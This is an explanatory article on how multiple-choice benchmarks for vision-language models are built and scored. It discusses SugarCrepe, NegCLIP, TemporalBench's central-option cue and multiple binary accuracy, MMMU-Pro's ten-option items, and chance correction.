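First, ChatGPT wrote the distractors, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible. The older method had changed "Two adult bears play fight in the water" to "Two adult bears play fight in the soda", while ChatGPT changed it to "A flock of ducks play fight in the water". Each distractor replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or two attributes, or added a new object or attribute. SugarCrepe left out shuffling, which rarely gives a sensible sentence, and negation, because "no" or "not" would give the distractor away.

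Next, people compared the new captions with the images and removed invalid distractors. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in the correct caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" may leave it true.

The third stage, adversarial refinement, discards items until the two text-only models can do no better than guess. It works as follows.

1. For each item, subtract the distractor's plausibility score from the correct caption's. A positive gap means that the plausibility model would choose correctly. Compute the grammar gap in the same way.
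2. Place the item on a square grid, with one gap on each axis. Both gaps run from −1 to 1.
3. Pair each cell with the cell directly opposite it through the centre of the grid, where both gaps have the opposite sign.
4. Keep every item in the emptier cell of the pair and an equally large random sample from the fuller one.

A hypothetical grid with four cells and 1,000 items shows the effect. Each entry gives the number of items before and after refinement.

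| | Distractor more grammatical | Correct caption more grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct caption more plausible | 250 → 150 | 500 → 100 |
| Distractor more plausible | 100 → 100 | 150 → 150 |

Before refinement, the plausibility model is right on the 750 items in the top row, and the grammar model is right on the 650 in the right-hand column. Refinement leaves 500 items, and each model is right on 250 of them.

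The real grid has 100 × 100 cells, because four cells would balance only the direction of the gaps, not their size. Suppose large plausibility gaps mostly favoured the correct caption and small ones mostly favoured the distractor. A model could then beat chance by choosing the more plausible caption when the gap is large and the less plausible one when it is small. With narrow cells, gaps of every size favour the correct caption about as often as the distractor.

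The finished benchmark has 7,512 items with two options each, so random guessing would score about 50%. The plausibility model scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on the seven types of distractor, and the grammar model scored 50.0% on all of them. People scored at least 97% on every type.

### What became of the training gains

By then, a popular remedy for CLIP's poor results was to train it on hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version, NegCLIP, adds a caption with swapped words for every training image, along with similar-looking images and their captions. It raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 81%, on attributes from 62% to 71%, and on shuffled COCO captions from 46% to 86%.

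Hsieh and colleagues retested this method. For a fair comparison, they applied the older editing methods to COCO captions and gave every item two options. They also fine-tuned one CLIP model on COCO without hard negatives, to separate the effect of the negatives from the effect of the extra training.

| Training | Old replace | Old swap | Old negate | Old shuffle | SugarCrepe replace | SugarCrepe swap | SugarCrepe add |
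|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no hard negatives | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| with replace negatives | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| with swap negatives | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 87.0% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| with negate negatives | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 64.3% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| NegCLIP as released | 85.7% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 90.5% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 87.3% |

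On the old tests, the released NegCLIP scored 9 to 27 points higher than the model trained without hard negatives. On SugarCrepe, it scored only 0.6 points higher on replacements, 4.5 on swaps and 1.7 on additions.

The smaller gains on SugarCrepe's replacements and additions could mean that there was less room to improve, since those scores started at about 85%. But scores on swaps started almost the same on both tests, at 68.8% on the old test and 70.8% on SugarCrepe, so room to improve does not explain why training on swaps added 25.7 points on the old test and 5.4 on SugarCrepe.

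The model trained on negations is the clearest example of a model learning a cue. It scored 99.5% on negations and its other scores hardly changed, as one would expect if it had learned to reject captions containing "no" or "not".

In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) also found that training only on edits that make a caption wrong can teach a model that every edit does so. In one example, a fine-tuned model correctly ranked the caption "brown grass" above the distractor "blue grass", but it ranked "chestnut grass", which is also correct, below "blue grass".

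When a test required two true captions to both outrank the distractor, accuracy fell by 12.9% for plain CLIP and by up to 38.7% for models fine-tuned on hard negatives, while people scored 99%. Some decline is inevitable, because a model that rates captions at random passes this test 33% of the time, compared with 50% when there is only one true caption. The much larger decline in the fine-tuned models suggests a fault in their training.

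Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) made the same change to SugarCrepe itself in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, adding a second correct caption in different words to 4,757 of its items. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained on purpose-made hard negatives lose a substantial part of their accuracy on this version.

### The cues that refinement left in place

Adversarial refinement balances only the cues that the two text-only models measure. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that other cues might remain, and a later audit found strong ones. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image-captioning model on COCO and gave it SugarCrepe's captions without the images. The model chose the caption it gave the higher average probability per word.

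The model averaged 82.4% across the seven types of distractor. Udandarao and colleagues compared it with one small CLIP model, which averaged 72.9%. A harder comparison uses the highest score on each type among Hsieh and colleagues' 17 CLIP models.

| SugarCrepe distractors | Captioning model without the image | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| replace object | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| replace attribute | 74.0% | 88.1% |
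| replace relation | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| swap object | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| swap attribute | 78.4% | 74.9% |
| add object | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| add attribute | 99.3% | 86.1% |

A model without the image still wins on five of the seven types. Only object and attribute replacements clearly reward looking at the photograph.

Distractors that add an object or attribute to the correct caption have an obvious weakness, because they are almost always longer than that caption. Every additional word lowers a sentence's total probability, and a language model that chose the caption with the higher total probability scored 92.0% on added objects. When the researchers divided by length, its score dropped to 16.3%, far below chance. Most of the answers can still be found from the text alone, because reversing every choice would give 83.7%.

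Writing style is another cue, because people wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the distractors. Familiarity with COCO's style therefore helps a model pick the correct caption. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the captioning model's score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested models closely related to the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used to refine SugarCrepe. The original model averaged 52.7%, but two related models trained to compare the meanings of sentences averaged about 68%. Balancing a benchmark against one model evidently does little to stop other models from spotting the wrong answers without the image.

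NegCLIP's gains on SugarCrepe were small even though the benchmark still contained shortcuts, and some of those gains may come from the shortcuts.

The audit mainly recommends taking correct captions and distractors from the same source. It also recommends using several distractors per image and requiring models to match several images and captions at once. Additional distractors can create a new problem if they are all edits of one caption, because the correct option is then often the one with the smallest total difference from the others.

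### ConMe and distractors written with the image in view

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ConMe*, criticised SugarCrepe for a different reason. ChatGPT wrote its distractors without seeing the images, so a distractor can be a sensible sentence but describe something unlikely in that particular scene. SugarCrepe was easy for newer models that combine image input with a full language model, seven of which averaged 88.6% on its replacement items.

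For ConMe, GPT-4V, which accepts images, wrote the questions and answers. GPT-4V and four smaller models first described each photograph. GPT-4V then compared the descriptions and wrote questions about details that the smaller models had missed. Each item had one correct answer and one distractor, so chance is again 50%. The four models answered the items, and the researchers discarded those that all four got right. GPT-4V then used the models' free-form answers to write a second, harder round of questions, which the researchers filtered the same way. This process produced 24,347 items about 919 images.

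| Models | SugarCrepe | ConMe |
|---|---|---|
| the four used as a filter, average | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| two other open models, average | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4V | 91.2% | 80.1% |

Most of the drop for the four filter models comes from the filter itself, which removes items that all four answer correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly and the filter removes 50 of those 80, the model is left with 30 correct answers out of 50, or 60%, even though the remaining questions are no harder than before. LLaVA-1.6, one of the four, scored about 80% on the second round before filtering and about 58% afterwards.

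The drops of 12 and 15 points for the two models not used in the filter are a fairer estimate. Even these may be slightly too large, because models with similar training tend to fail on the same items.

Huang and colleagues found errors in about 20% of the items they checked by hand. The seven models averaged 64.8% on the 1,000 items that passed and 65.3% on the full set, so the errors do not explain the low scores.

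### Training newer models on hard negatives

NegCLIP's results did not settle whether hard negatives could teach these newer models something useful. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) ran a controlled test with three such models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study introduces CompHall, a set of 2,860 template-generated questions about position, colour, number, and parts and wholes. Each question has three options, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. For example, if a person stands to the right of a car, the wrong options are "left of" and "above".

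Chodavarapu trained the models on 1,996 questions and tested them on 423 questions about other images. Training rewarded the correct answer and pushed the model to score it above both distractors. The blind test replaced each image with a plain gray one. The scores after training are averages over three runs.

| Model | With image, before | With image, after | Gray image, before | Gray image, after |
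|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 51.1% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% | 59.8% | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% | 52.6% | 45.9% | 48.8% |

Only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly with the image. The other two models gained more without the image than with it, which suggests that they learned patterns in the questions and options.

CompHall also has the same flaw as ARO. Its part–whole questions pair statements such as "the man is wearing the pants" with "the pants is wearing the man". On 500 additional questions of this kind, six models, three of them more recent, scored between 66% and 95% without the image. With one of the two prompts, all six scored higher with the gray image than with the real one.

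CV-Bench, a separate benchmark, gave a more favourable result. Its questions about spatial relations have two options, and Chodavarapu asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the scores. The control groups were models trained on only some of the question types.

| Model | No extra training | All types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
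| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Without the image, all three models stayed below 59% on these questions, so the improvement depends on the image. Most of the improvement also depends on including spatial questions in the training data. LLaVA-NeXT learned more than a few fixed answers, since it gained 13.4 points on questions about "above" and "below" after training only on questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right". The skill carried over poorly to true-or-false statements about spatial relations, where no model gained more than about three points.

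The hard negatives may have contributed little. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when Chodavarapu trained it on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% in a matching run that also used the hard negatives. Each score comes from a single run.

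## TemporalBench: when every distractor is an edit of the correct answer

If SugarCrepe's two-option method is extended to four options, all three distractors are edits of the correct caption. The correct caption then usually resembles each distractor more than the distractors resemble one another. A model can often find it without looking at the picture by choosing the caption most similar to the other three, even when all four are grammatical and plausible.

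Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) noticed this cue while building *TemporalBench*, a benchmark of short videos. They measured how strongly GPT-4o follows the cue without seeing the video, and proposed a different way of scoring to remove it.

### The caption in the middle

Suppose a video shows someone cutting ginger, and each distractor changes a different detail of the correct caption. The table shows how many details differ between each caption and the other three.

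| | Caption | Differences from the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the left hand slowly cuts two slices | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |
| B | the left hand slowly cuts three slices (correct) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| C | the right hand slowly cuts three slices | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |
| D | the left hand quickly cuts three slices | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |

Caption A differs from the correct caption, B, only in the number of slices. It differs from C in two details, because A has the wrong number and C has the wrong hand. B has the fewest total differences from the other captions, which makes it the central option. Taking the majority version of each detail also identifies B. Three of the four captions mention the left hand, three say "slowly" and three say "three slices", but only B has all three details.

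Adding more distractors of this kind makes the correct caption stand out more. If n distractors each change a different detail, the correct caption has a total of n differences from the other options, while each distractor has 2n − 1. With ten options, the totals are 9 and 17. Repeating the question with the options reordered, as the benchmark MMBench does, would not remove this clue, because the wording stays the same.

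Four captions have no centre if they combine two details in every possible way.

| | three slices | two slices |
|---|---|---|
| left hand | correct | distractor |
| right hand | distractor | distractor |

Each caption now differs from two others in one detail and from the third in both, so its differences always total 4. Each hand and each number appears twice, so a majority vote ends in a tie.

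The drawback of this balanced set is that a model able to detect only which hand holds the knife can rule out two distractors and guess correctly half the time. In the first set, the same ability rules out one distractor and leaves three options. But a model with no visual input can score 100% on sets of the first kind by picking the central option. Balanced sets have no central option, so the same model scores 25% on them.

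Another solution is for every distractor to change the same detail, for example the number of slices to two, four or five. Any two captions then differ in one detail, so every total is 3, although "three" and "four" are still in the middle of the range.

These captions are illustrations, not published results. A real edit may change several words, and two edits may change the same phrase.

### What GPT-4o chose without the video

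TemporalBench has 2,179 clips of up to 20 seconds, showing activities such as cooking, housework and gymnastics. Paid workers wrote detailed captions for most of the clips, and the researchers then corrected and extended them. The captions average 42 words, compared with 11 in the datasets that supplied the clips, so they contain many details that can be changed to make wrong answers.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the distractors. They either replaced a word or phrase, changing "three slices" to "two slices", for example, or reversed the order of two events. After the researchers reviewed the results, 9,867 distractors remained, or about 4.5 per caption.

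To test the cue, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o sets of four captions without the video. In one version, all three distractors were edits of the correct caption. In the other, one distractor was an edit of the correct caption, and the other two were edits of that distractor. This put the first distractor at the centre of the set and the correct caption at the edge.

| How the distractors were made | Chose the correct caption | Chose the first distractor |
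|---|---|---|
| all three from the correct caption | 83.3% | 6.4% |
| one from the correct caption, two from the first distractor | 17.7% | 66.4% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 6.4% instead of 17.7% for the correct caption in the second version, apparently by mistake.

The first result corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 78%, even though GPT-4o saw no video. Replacing two distractors lowered its accuracy to below the 25% chance level. The model was evidently choosing the central caption most of the time, whether or not that caption was correct.

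If the centre were the only cue, the three outer captions in the second version should have received about equal shares. Instead, the correct caption got 17.7%, while the other two distractors got 15.9% between them, or about 8% each. The correct caption therefore had some other advantage, perhaps because it was more plausible or because a person wrote it.

The experiment tested one model from 2024 and did not measure how much the cue raises scores when the video is present. But a model that scores 83% without the video can gain at most 17 points from seeing it, so such items leave little room for measuring vision.

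### The same cue in exams for people

Cai and colleagues write that people can also beat chance with cues like this one, and they cite Furman and Wang's *Similarity Effect and Optimal Control of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (2008). That study does not support the claim, because it did not test whether people can guess an answer from its wording. Furman and Wang simulated a circuit of neurons that decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, and compared the simulation with data from monkeys. The similar options were neighbouring directions of movement.

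*Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) provides better evidence. It sets out three formal rules for deducing the correct answer from the options alone, applies them to two intelligence tests, and reports an experiment that supported the idea.

Exam writers call this cue "convergence". DeVore, Stewart and Stewart (2016), in *Examining the effects of testwiseness in conceptual physics evaluations*, explain that it can arise when someone writes the correct answer first and then gives the distractors some of its features. But not every set of options contains the cue. Smith (1998), in *Multiple-Choice Answers*, printed five sets from an Ohio high school graduation test without their questions. In one set, the options are 2⅝, 3⅜, 3⅞ and 2⅞ inches. The last two have the most in common with the rest, since each shares its whole number with one option and its fraction with another,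 but the correct answer is 2⅝.

The cue may also matter little to people who know the subject. DeVore and colleagues made two versions of a standard physics test with various extra cues. The cues had little effect on the scores of 475 students tested at the end of their courses. The researchers expect such cues to matter more before a course, when students have to guess more often. By the same reasoning, the central option should matter most to a model that can't make out the video.

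NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, recommends removing repeated terms from the options. It also accepts convergence that points to a wrong answer, as in the second version of the GPT-4o experiment. This works for an occasional item but not as a general rule, because if the central option were always wrong, a model could learn to avoid it and score 33% by guessing among the other three. In four-option items with a clear centre, the central option has to be correct a quarter of the time so that neither choosing it nor avoiding it beats chance.

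### Asking about one distractor at a time

Cai and colleagues chose a different remedy, which they call multiple binary accuracy. The model answers M separate questions, each with the correct caption and one distractor, instead of one question with all M distractors. It gets credit for the item only if it answers every question correctly. With only two captions in a question, each differs from the other by the same amount, so neither can be central.

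The chance level for an item with M distractors is (1/2)^M. With three distractors, it is 12.5%, compared with 25% for an ordinary four-option question. Whenever there is more than one distractor, (1/2)^M is smaller than 1/(M + 1), the chance level for an ordinary multiple-choice question, but the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.

The model has to answer each question in a separate session because the correct caption appears in every pair and each distractor in only one. A model with access to the earlier pairs could find the answer by counting how often each caption appears.

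The table compares binary accuracy, the share of pairs answered correctly, with multiple binary accuracy. The human test-takers were paid workers who had not written the captions.

| | Binary accuracy | Multiple binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o without the video | 67.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o with one frame | 70.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o with 16 frames | 75.7% | 38.5% |
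| people | 89.7% | 67.9% |

The fall from 75.7% to 38.5% comes mostly from requiring several correct answers at once, though Cai and colleagues present it as evidence that the stricter score tests whether a model really understands the video. A model that is right on 75.7% of pairs, with each answer independent of the others, would get four out of four right only 33% of the time. Human scores fall for the same reason. Neither score is an ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, so the gap between them does not measure how much accuracy models gained by picking the central option.

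All-or-nothing scoring also increases the effect of invalid distractors. If 5% of distractors were invalid and spread at random, 14% of items with three distractors would contain at least one, and a model that understood the video perfectly could lose all credit for those items. On the gymnastics clips, people reached a multiple binary accuracy of only 36.1%. Cai and colleagues suggest that experts would do better, but some of the distractors may also be invalid.

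### The advantage that remains without the video

GPT-4o still scores well above chance without the video in the binary format, which removes the central option. After correction for chance, its binary accuracy is 35% without the video and 51% with it, so it keeps about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when the video is removed. Cai and colleagues also tested 15 multimodal models with several frames of each clip, and 11 of them had a lower multiple binary accuracy than GPT-4o had with no frames.

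Seeing the video raises accuracy even less in the benchmark's long-video test. GPT-4o's multiple binary accuracy was 28.2% without the video and 32.7% with 64 frames. The videos in this test run for up to 20 minutes. The correct caption joins the captions of several clips, and each distractor differs from it in one clip's caption.

The table breaks down binary accuracy on the short clips (chance is 50%) by the kind of detail changed, which suggests where the remaining advantage comes from. It leaves out the smallest group, which has 129 distractors.

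| What the distractor changes | GPT-4o without the video | GPT-4o with the video | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| how often an action happens | 59.8% | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| what performs it, such as the left or right hand | 60.1% | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| direction of movement | 61.5% | 67.9% | 85.9% |
| order of two events | 69.3% | 75.8% | 89.1% |
| strength of movement | 70.0% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| the action itself | 73.7% | 80.6% | 91.9% |
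| other details | 68.6% | 85.6% | 93.4% |

Without the video, GPT-4o does worst on questions about how often an action happens and which hand performs it. A caption contains few clues about whether the cook cut two slices or three. An unlikely action is easier to reject because the rest of the caption describes what the person is doing. General knowledge therefore probably accounts for much of the advantage.

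GPT-4o wrote some of the distractors, so it may also recognise a language model's writing. But Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote distractors too and scored only 58.1% across all the pairs without the video, so helping to write them does not guarantee a high score.

Although TemporalBench is about movement and time, the video helps most on "other details" (the last row of the table), the replacements that do not concern actions. It adds 17 points there and only 5 to 8 points on each of the other kinds in the table. On those other kinds, GPT-4o achieves more than half of its advantage over chance without the video.

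### What shared wording does

A distractor that changes only one detail of the correct caption has almost the same length and style, which removes cues such as the extra length of some SugarCrepe distractors. But the changed detail can still be easy to reject without the video. For example, "the left hand slowly cuts three pianos" shares as many words with the correct caption as "the left hand slowly cuts two slices", but only the first is obviously implausible.

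The TemporalBench results fit this distinction. Nearly all the benchmark's distractors share most of their words with the correct caption, yet GPT-4o's accuracy when given the video ranges from 64.7% to 85.6% depending on what the distractor changes.

A text-only experiment tested the effect of similar spelling more directly. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B four-option questions from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. They then replaced the distractors with the three other answers that shared the most three-character sequences with the correct one. For example, "1427" and "1428" share the sequence "142".

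The full model's accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%, although its number of wrong answers rose by half. The accuracy of a compressed version, with some of its weights set to zero, fell by a similar amount, from 86.8% to 82.1%.

Answers with similar spelling can have unrelated meanings. "Portland" shares several letter sequences with "Portugal", but a model can easily rule it out when the question asks for a country. The experiment shows that overlap in spelling adds little difficulty by itself. It does not test distractors that are close in meaning to the correct answer, such as "foxhound" when the answer is "beagle".

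Spelling may matter more to young readers than to language models, perhaps partly because young readers sometimes misread words, which models rarely do. Ludewig et al. (2023), in *The features of plausible but incorrect options*, analysed the answers of 924 German fourth graders to a vocabulary test. Distractors with similar spelling or related meaning made the items harder and better at separating strong pupils from weak ones.

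### Later benchmarks

*PerceptionLM* (2025), which introduces open models and a video benchmark, uses multiple binary accuracy for its questions about fine details. Each item has three two-option questions about the same video, so chance is 12.5%.

*MESH* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether video models describe things that are not there, argues against binary questions. Video models usually receive only some of the frames, which can make a yes-or-no question ambiguous, while a list of options lets the model compare answers. *MESH* also argues that binary scores range only from 50% to 100%, so models with similar abilities are hard to tell apart.

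Both objections are weak when applied to multiple binary accuracy. In TemporalBench, the model compares two captions rather than answering yes or no to a single statement. With three pairs per item, chance is 12.5%, which leaves a wider range below a perfect score than the 25% chance level of an ordinary four-option question. Needing three questions per item instead of one is a more practical drawback.

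In other benchmarks, whoever writes the distractors, often a language model, is still told to make small edits to the correct answer. In *Keep It in Mind* (2026), a benchmark of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, a language model writes one distractor at a time. It is instructed to keep the sentence pattern of the correct answer, change one concrete attribute and make a different type of error from the existing distractors. If the model follows these instructions exactly, it produces the arrangement in the first ginger table, with the correct answer in the centre.

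A small change to the instructions would avoid this. The first distractor could change only the hand, the second only the number of slices, and the third both, which would give the balanced set.

*IV-Bench* (2025), whose questions combine a video with a still image, has ten options per item. Its guidelines for writing distractors suggest replacing a visual detail or a number, adding or leaving out information, or changing the order of events. If all nine distractors were separate edits of this kind, the correct answer would be very easy to find. But the guidelines also suggest conclusions that would be right for a different image, which need not be close copies of the correct answer, so the central cue may be weaker in practice.

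Rules about style do not address the problem. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a four-option benchmark about online tutoring videos, requires its options to have the same grammatical structure and level of detail, and lengths within 20% of their average. The first set of ginger captions meets these requirements and still has a centre. *VIRA-Bench* also requires that the question and options alone do not give the answer away. That rule would exclude the set, but the language model that writes the items may fail to detect the cue.

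A blind test can reveal the cue only if the model can exploit it. *A³Bench* (2026), a benchmark about aggressive behaviour in videos, includes items whose options are full descriptions of who did what to whom. Without the video, LLaVA-Video-7B scored no higher than 25% on any type of question, so it evidently used no strong cue in the options, though a more capable model might. On TemporalBench's pairs, the small language model Vicuna-7B scored 50.5% without the video, almost exactly chance, while GPT-4o scored 67.7% on the same text.

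Benchmark designers can also check for the central cue without running a model. For each item, a program can count the words that differ between each pair of options, find the option with the smallest total difference from the others, and record whether it is correct. If the cue is absent, that option should be correct in about 25% of four-option items, with ties broken at random.

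## MMMU-Pro: going from four options to ten

TemporalBench makes lucky guesses rarer by splitting each item into several two-option questions. More commonly, a benchmark keeps one question and adds wrong answers. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with figures, reports results on the same items with about four options and with about ten, which shows how much the number of options affects accuracy.

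### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

The parent benchmark, MMMU, has 11,550 questions about charts, maps, chemical structures and other figures. About 50 university students collected the questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023, *MMMU*). About 94% are multiple-choice, usually with four options.

Language models could answer some MMMU questions without the figure. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagram in which students have to label the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image, then picked the correct option using the usual order of the stages. The researchers made three changes to the benchmark.

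MMMU-Pro first removed questions that models could answer without the images. Four text-only models attempted every question ten times each, and a model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. The researchers dropped any question that at least three of the four models could answer. A question therefore stayed in even if two models got it right every time, as long as the other two could not answer it. The researchers drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject, and experts later discarded 70 that had little to do with their images.

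For the other 1,730, GPT-4o wrote additional options and Claude 3.5 removed irrelevant or illogical ones. A human reviewer then corrected or replaced the flawed options, and two more experts checked the result. Some items still have fewer than ten options. A question about which of three photographs shows a panning blur has seven, including "Both Photo 1 and Photo 2" and "None of the above".

Finally, annotators made a second version of each item by photographing or screenshotting a display that showed the question, options and figure together. The model receives only this picture. The overall MMMU-Pro score is the average of the model's accuracy on the two ten-option versions.

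### Separating the changes

The models Yue and colleagues tested scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower overall on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. The table breaks down the second-smallest and the largest of these drops.

| | GPT-4o | VILA-1.5-40B |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation questions | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 54.0% | 35.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options inside the image | 49.7% | 14.1% |
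| MMMU-Pro, overall score | 51.9% | 25.0% |

The difference between the first and second rows reflects both the filter and a change of sample, since only 577 of the MMMU-Pro items come from the 900 validation questions. The options are the same in the third and fourth rows, but GPT-4o's score drops by four points and VILA-1.5-40B's falls almost to chance.

Only the step from four options to ten isolates the effect of the number of options. In that step, the two models lose about the same amount, 10.7 and 10.9 points. The paper also lists a 15.1-point difference for GPT-4o under added options, but that figure compares the ten-option score with the original MMMU score, so it includes the effect of filtering.

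### Correcting the scores for chance

Some of the 10.7 points are simply lost luck. The paper puts random guessing at 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten. The second figure is above 10% because of the items with shorter lists. For GPT-4o, the chance-corrected scores are

four options: (64.7 − 24.9) / (100 − 24.9) = 53.0%

ten options: (54.0 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8) = 47.2%

If GPT-4o's score after correcting for guessing had stayed at 53.0%, it would have scored 59.0% with ten options. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain 5.7 points of the drop, about half, and the other 5.0 points have another cause.

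| Model | Four options | Ten options | Four, corrected | Ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.3% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 40.5% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.8% | 25.3% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 33.9% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 8.0% |

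Qwen2-VL-2B lost 9.5 points, nearly as many as GPT-4o, but its corrected score hardly changed. It was the only one of the 22 models whose corrected score did not fall. GPT-4o mini's corrected score fell the most.

The prompt can affect a model's score more than the number of options does. Yue and colleagues ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning and kept the higher score. On the ten-option items, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% with reasoning and 42.7% without. This 12.3-point difference is larger than the 8.7 points it lost when the options went from four to ten.

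### Why the corrected scores still fall

Elimination is one possible reason. As shown earlier, a model that can answer 40% of the items without guessing, and can rule out two of the three distractors on the rest, scores 70% with four options, or 60% after correction for guessing. With six more distractors, its score depends on how many of them it can rule out.

| New distractors it can rule out | Options left | Accuracy | Corrected score |
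|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 2 | 70% | 67% |
| four | 4 | 55% | 50% |
| none | 8 | 47.5% | 42% |

The model can answer the same 40% of questions without guessing in every row. In the middle row, it also rejects two in three distractors, the same share as before, yet its corrected score drops by ten points. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that the model could answer fewer questions without guessing than its four-option score suggested.

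Some MMMU-Pro distractors are easy to reject without the image. One item asks which statement about "the elliptical orbit of a planet" is true. Five of the ten options contradict the word "elliptical", for example "the planet's orbit is a perfect circle". The other five place the Sun at different points in the diagram, so a model that can't see the diagram but rules out the first five has a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

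Other distractors, especially numerical ones, are close to the correct answer. An engineering item asks for the minimum diameter of a copper bar, and its original options are 35.7 mm (correct), 45.7 mm and 55.7 mm. The longer version has nine values, spaced 5 mm apart from 20.7 to 60.7 mm. A model that picks the option nearest its own result will answer the original version correctly with any result below 40.7 mm, but it needs a result between 33.2 and 38.2 mm to answer the longer version correctly.

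Yue and colleagues use this item as an example of a lucky guess, because GPT-4o reasoned incorrectly in both versions but chose 35.7 mm in the short one. The example is imperfect because the new options in the long version did not mislead GPT-4o. It calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm, which was also in the short list.

Invalid distractors may also account for some of the drop. One item shows circles that shrink along a diagonal and asks which option "best describes the image". The keyed answer is "A rhythm with a more rare form of repetition". GPT-4o chose "A rhythm created by using different sizes of elements". Yue and colleagues count this as a mistake, though it seems at least as good a description.

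### Human scores without new human tests

Yue and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the original MMMU study, in which 90 final-year students, three per subject, answered the validation questions and could consult their textbooks. They did not test anyone on the longer lists of options, although doing so could have shown how many questions had become faulty.

The students in the middle performance group wrote out solutions to 532 of the 577 shared items and got 462 of those right. They answered the other 45 without a written solution and got 12 right. The estimate treats these 45 answers as guesses and counts only 4 as correct, which lowers accuracy from 82.1% to 80.8%.

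This estimate assumes that no student who had worked out an answer would have preferred one of the new options. It would be the same if a tenth of the new distractors were also correct. Yue and colleagues use the same estimate for the version with the question inside the image. By contrast, Chao and colleagues tested people again when they added options to the Visual7W items.

### Changes in ranking

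GPT-4o scores one point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four options and one point lower with ten. With 1,730 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so neither difference is reliable.

Ten-option questions are more useful for comparing weak models. Qwen2-VL-2B leads LLaVA-NeXT-13B by 0.9 points with four options, where random guessing accounts for most of both scores, and by 5.5 points with ten.

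### Up to one hundred options

A text-only experiment went far beyond ten options and avoided some of the uncertainties in MMMU-Pro. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked language models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100 sentences. They used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout and tested each one 1,000 times at every list length, changing the distractors and the order each time. Every distractor had to pass three spell checkers, so few should contain errors themselves.

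The distractors came from either an easy pool of simpler sentences or a full pool that also included harder ones. The scores below are corrected for chance.

| Model | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options | Easy pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 90.1% | 20.4% | 79.8% |
| A.X-4.0 | 85.3% | 56.2% | 95.1% |
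| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 74.9% | 13.1% | 71.2% |

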